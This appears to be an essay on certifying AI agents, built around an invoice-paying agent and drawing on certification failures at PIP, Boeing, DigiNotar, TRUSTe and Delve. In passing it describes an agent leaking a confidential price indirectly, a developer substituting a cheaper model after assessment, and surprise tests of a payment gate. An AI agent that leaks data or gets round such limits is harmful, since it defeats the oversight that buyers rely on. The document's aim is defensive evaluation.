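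Bena and colleagues explain that a certifier may set no threshold for how much the order affects the choices. They describe a certificate that would list the property "resilience to order bias" for a module with a measured bias of 0.64, which means that 64 per cent of its choices changed on average. A careful buyer could find this figure in the evidence included in the certificate, but someone who read only the name of the property would be badly misled.

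The researchers acknowledge that the scheme is not yet ready for wide use. The certifier has to define all the acceptable behaviours by hand, which is a lot of work. If a developer keeps the model's training secret, the certifier either leaves training out of the assessment or relies on the available documents. The researchers plan to work on partial assessments, reusable templates and the roles of the different parties.

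Research on groups of agents has also produced tests for particular properties, such as whether agents that exchange confidential data leak it. Bena and colleagues mention a method by Evertz and colleagues in which the tester puts a secret key into an agent's instructions, tells the agent not to reveal it, and then tries to extract it from the output. An assessor could adapt this for the reading and sending agents by planting a false price of €91.37 in the price lists and searching the outgoing letters for it. Finding the price would prove a leak, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that there was none, because the sending agent could reveal the price without quoting it, for example by rejecting every offer above €91.

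## What past certification failures show

AI agents haven't been certified for long enough for anyone to know how often the certificates are wrong. Other industries have a longer record, and courts, official inquiries and researchers have examined some of their failures closely. Approvals of breast implants, an airliner and an issuer of web certificates were less reliable than people thought, as was a privacy seal for websites. The reasons differed, and some apply more directly than others to an agent that pays invoices.

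### PIP and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Directive 93/42, the EU's medical device law at the time, required PIP to involve a notified body before selling them in Europe. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system. PIP's files listed an approved medical-grade gel as the filling, but its workers filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

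TÜV's auditors announced their visits and relied on the procedures and records that PIP showed them. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The fraud went on for years. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

PIP was insolvent by then, so patients sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the directive required of a certifier. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt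 v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. Once there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

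The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set the reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent, so a patient's chances against the same certifier depended a good deal on where she sued.

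Under the EU judgment, a certifier has to investigate further once it has grounds for suspicion. But an auditor who sees only what the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to become suspicious. The simplest remedy would have been to analyse the gel in a few implants from a hospital's stock, which PIP could not have prepared. The EU's newer Medical Device Regulation partly addresses this by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

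The developer of the invoice agent could commit the same fraud with less effort by submitting an expensive model for assessment and then serving customers a cheaper one under the same name. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the buyer cannot see which one is processing its invoices. An assessor could check by opening an account as an ordinary customer and rerunning some of the original test invoices. The assessor would not have to wait for a forbidden payment, because two models will usually differ in smaller ways, such as how they summarise an invoice.

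Substitution is much harder to hide if the ceiling depends on a payment gate that runs on the buyer's own network. The certificate can include a cryptographic hash of the gate's program file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Unlike PIP's customers, who had no such check for silicone, the buyer can calculate the hash of its own copy in a second and compare it with the certificate's.

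### The Boeing 737 MAX and a function that grew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified half a century earlier. Boeing employees did much of the checking, under a programme that lets the FAA delegate such work to manufacturers.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when two kinds of sensor reading both passed set thresholds. After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped requiring one of the two readings. A single faulty sensor could then repeatedly trigger movements about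 four times as large as the original limit.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the stronger version, but key certification engineers did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

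After investigating the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, along with pressure to compete with Airbus and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. An earlier version of the findings, quoted by Good Morning America, accused Boeing of failing to classify MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, as critical to safety and of playing down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot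 training.

CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reported that investigators also concluded the aircraft had met the FAA's existing standards but was still unsafe. Better compliance checks alone might therefore not have been enough.

Delegation is the best-known fault in this case, but an assessor with no ties to Boeing could have made the same mistake. If given only the first description of MCAS, that assessor would have assessed the weaker version and might reasonably have approved it. The change most likely to have caught the problem is a rule that reopened the safety assessment whenever MCAS was changed to do more, with an FAA engineer deciding when to close it. That engineer would have had to ask what happens when the one remaining sensor fails.

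An agent's powers can grow in the same way. Suppose the agent at first only drafts payments and a clerk sends them. The assessor sensibly spends little time on it because the clerk checks everything. The developer then lets the agent send small payments itself, and later raises the limit to €5,000 because customers find the approvals tedious. Each change looks minor and the product keeps its name, but the agent on sale can now do much more than the one that was assessed. This risk is greater for software than for aircraft because a developer can make all these changes in an afternoon. Reassessment is also easier to enforce for software. The bank could issue a credential limited to the powers in the certificate, so that a more powerful version would not work until the assessor had approved it.

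Boeing also assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Planting a false invoice can test a similar assumption, that managers read each invoice before approving it, and is cheaper and safer than testing pilots' reactions in flight.

One advantage of certifying agents rather than aircraft is that the certifier has less reason to hesitate after a failure. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash, partly because grounding a fleet is very expensive. Suspending an invoice agent's certificate need not stop the firm's payments.

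### DigiNotar and the stolen power to issue certificates

When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate to confirm that it belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers accept them from every authority on a built-in list. Anyone who obtains a false certificate for google.com and intercepts a user's connection can pose as Google and read that user's email.

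DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system complied with European standards for issuing certificates. The certification ran from November 2010 to November 2013, with an audit every year. It covered the most important services, including registration and the generation and revocation of certificates.

An intruder got into DigiNotar's network during the first of those three years. DigiNotar hired Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, whose findings in Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, give this sequence:

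| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Earliest traces of the intruder |
| 10 July | The intruder creates a false certificate for Google's websites |
| 19 to 27 July | DigiNotar discovers and revokes 332 other false certificates |
| 4 August | Use of the false Google certificate begins to rise quickly |
| 29 August | The public learns of the false certificate, and DigiNotar revokes it |

The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates. Connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran, received the false certificate for Google. The first known public warning came from an Iranian user whose Chrome browser had rejected it.

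Fox-IT found elementary faults at DigiNotar, which went bankrupt after the intrusion. All the certificate-issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and a weak password gave access to all of them. The servers were in a physically very secure room but could be reached over the company's network. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the machines that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. CIO later reported from Fox-IT's final investigation that DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments but had allowed many exceptions between them. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate-issuing servers, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*.

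The public evidence does not establish that the auditors were to blame, because it does not show how closely they examined the network or whether its faults were there when they did. An earlier PricewaterhouseCoopers audit report, signed by de Bruijn (2008), warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that later changes could invalidate its conclusions. Such warnings are fair, but few people who depended on DigiNotar's certificates would have read them. After the breach, a participant in a Mozilla discussion with Wilson (2011) quoted an audit opinion that DigiNotar had "maintained effective controls" and asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from the same firm.

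Another security firm already carried out regular penetration tests for DigiNotar, so adding one to the audit might not have helped. Either those tests missed the faults or DigiNotar did not fix them. The official inquiry, the Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar*, focused more on the certificates' users. It examined how the government, one of those users, protected its digital communication with citizens, and called for strong improvement.

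A public log of every certificate would probably have been the most useful single change. If browsers had rejected any certificate missing from the log, the intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate to use it, and Google could have noticed it in July. Google engineers later developed such a system, Certificate Transparency, and the major browsers now rely on it. Website owners can search the log for false certificates in their own names, so the system does not depend on the authority's security or the auditor's skill.

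#### Stolen credentials and missing records

The payment gate holds the bank credential, so an intruder who takes over its server can pay anyone any amount. The gate's certificate would still describe the gate's code accurately, just as DigiNotar may still have had the procedures its auditors had approved. The intruder could also delete the gate's log. Fox-IT found that someone had deleted log entries on several of DigiNotar's servers, and DigiNotar's records contained no trace of the false Google certificate.

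For the invoice agent, a monitor that checks the bank's records against the approvals can serve the same purpose as the public log, provided it runs about every hour on a separate computer that the gate cannot write to. The monitor would not prevent the first fraudulent payment, but the firm would learn of it the same day. The bank could also enforce its own limit on the credential, which would protect the firm even if an intruder controlled the gate.

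DigiNotar's system for checking certificates had another weakness that a register of certified agents could easily repeat. Browsers can query an authority's server to check whether a certificate with a given serial number is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of revoking, including those it had no record of issuing. This was normal under the technical standard. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the response for unknown serial numbers to "revoked". When a bank checks an agent's certificate, the register should likewise treat an unknown certificate as invalid.

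Browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates for any website, so its failure endangered people who had never been its customers. A break-in at the payment gate of one firm's invoice agent mainly endangers that firm. A closer parallel to DigiNotar is a cloud provider whose permission layer stores the bank credentials of thousands of firms.

### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. The sites assessed their own practices, agreed to TRUSTe's rules and paid a fee of up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) investigated whether the seal helped people identify trustworthy sites.

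Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that did not come from TRUSTe, and took it from SiteAdvisor, a company that sent automated visitors to websites. The program entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the software on offer, installed it on virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman combined these results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the web's most popular sites:

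| | With TRUSTe seal | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. TRUSTe's members might have run more complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways, so Edelman also compared sites that offered downloads or email forms. Among these, the ones with the seal still did worse.

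Economists call this adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains a lot. If the seal is easy to get, the sites that most need to look honest will be the keenest applicants. Edelman found signs that the problem had grown as the scheme expanded. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. (Those figures assume that a site's later behaviour is a good guide to its earlier behaviour.)

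TRUSTe's enforcement was also weak. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

#### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) objected to an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It said that about 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that one of the four offenders Edelman had named was on its membership list by mistake and had never had a seal.

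Some of this is persuasive. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper disclosed, and errors in the membership list could affect the count of 50. Many of the offences were also outside TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how many emails a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, produced 485 emails a week to a single test address. But the narrow scope does not excuse much, because someone who sees a seal with the word "trust" in it is unlikely to expect that many emails.

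If every applicant had to improve, as claimed, certified sites may have improved and still have been worse than average. Edelman's comparison shows what a visitor could infer from the seal, but not how the seal affected the sites.

A better scheme would have needed a rule about conduct that visitors care about, and a test of whether sites followed it. SiteAdvisor's method of signing up with a fresh address and counting the emails would have caught Maxmoolah. Stricter vetting may also help. BBBOnLine, a competing seal that examined applicants in more detail, had only three untrustworthy sites among 287. Three is too few to prove much, and Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine among the more complicated sites was also unfavourable, though not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy programme to new ones.

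#### A seal for spending limits

The invented certificate that raised a buyer's estimate from 70 to 78 per cent did so because sound agents were more likely to have it than unsound ones. Edelman derives the same condition for website seals, and TRUSTe's real figures do not meet it. About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. If certificates for agents followed that ratio, learning that an agent was certified should lower the buyer's estimate:

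0.7 × 0.17 / (0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.38) ≈ 0.51

A voluntary scheme for agents that relies mainly on developers' answers to a questionnaire could attract developers with weak controls. A developer that sets limits only by instructing the model has more to gain from a badge than one that can show customers a working mechanism that blocks actions outside the limits. Independent testing of the limits would make it harder for the first developer to get a badge, provided the certifier is willing to fail paying applicants.

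Edelman's result probably applies least to large buyers, such as banks, whose purchasing departments can ask for the test report. Small firms that choose an invoice agent from an app store are in much the same position as online shoppers who glanced at a TRUSTe seal before ordering.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other evidence of compliance, of faking much of that evidence. According to Inc., the allegations were of identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and the use of unaccredited overseas firms. Inc. also reported that several clients, including the software company Lovable, had announced they were moving to competitors.

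Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports, that similar wording is normal because companies use standard controls, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are only templates for customers to adapt. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers for falling short of the company's own standards. Kaushik offered them free repeat audits, stopped any automation that interacted with audits and said the firm was removing some auditors from its network. Kaushik also attributed the accusations to an attacker who had stolen company data.

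These allegations are still disputed, and they are much weaker evidence than a court judgment or Fox-IT's investigation. But Delve itself said in its first reply that it gave customers a draft report to edit, and that auditors then tested the controls and issued the final version. An auditor who starts from a nearly finished favourable report may find it harder to reach an unfavourable conclusion.

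For the invoice agent, a platform might similarly generate a report that the payment gate had blocked every order above €5,000, for an auditor to confirm. The buyer should then ask the auditor, not the platform, for the dates and amounts of the orders that the auditor tried to get past the gate. The auditor should have its own records of these.

### Failures, successes and what nobody counts

PIP and DigiNotar are known mostly because something went wrong. If an auditor's visit once dissuaded another manufacturer from buying industrial silicone, there were no injuries or court judgments to record it. We can therefore learn a lot from such scandals about how certification can fail, but almost nothing about how often it does. The same is true of ROCA and EUCLEAK, the flaws in certified chips. The FAA made a related point after the House report, saying that its processes had "consistently produced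 safe aircraft designs" (quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). The agency was defending itself, but airline travel is very safe, and two crashes of one model do not show that aircraft certification is useless.

Edelman's study is stronger evidence on this point because it counted both the certified sites that behaved well and those that did not. But to learn whether inspection improves anything, researchers need to compare inspected organisations with similar ones that went uninspected only by chance.

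Levine, Toffel and Johnson's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not. In the following years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and their injuries cost 26 per cent less. The researchers found no sign that inspection had reduced employment or sales, or made firms less likely to survive.

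This is good evidence that on-site inspections by outsiders can prevent harm. The improvement was modest, since about nine in ten injuries still happened. The inspectors were also public officials who could impose fines and did not need the employer's business the following year. A private certifier whom the developer selects and pays has neither advantage. The Gujarat experiment is more relevant to private assessors, because it made private auditors more honest by changing who chose, paid and checked them.

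A similar experiment with AI agents would be fairly easy to run. The owner of a certification scheme could give surprise tests to a random half of its certified agents, then use bank records to compare the two halves' unapproved payments a year later. The number of agents needed depends on the size of the tests' effect. Suppose each agent handles 24,000 invoices a year and makes an unapproved payment on one in 10,000, or 2.4 a year. If these payments occur independently, the experiment would need about 700 agents in each half to have a conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9.4 per cent reduction. If the tests halved the number of unapproved payments, 20 agents in each half would be enough.

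A large effect is plausible where a surprise test reveals a way around the gate, because closing that route stops that type of violation completely. It is less likely where the ceiling is only an instruction and the developer does not know how to make the model follow it more reliably. These figures understate the number of agents the experiment would need, because repeated attacks on the same weakness would not be independent.
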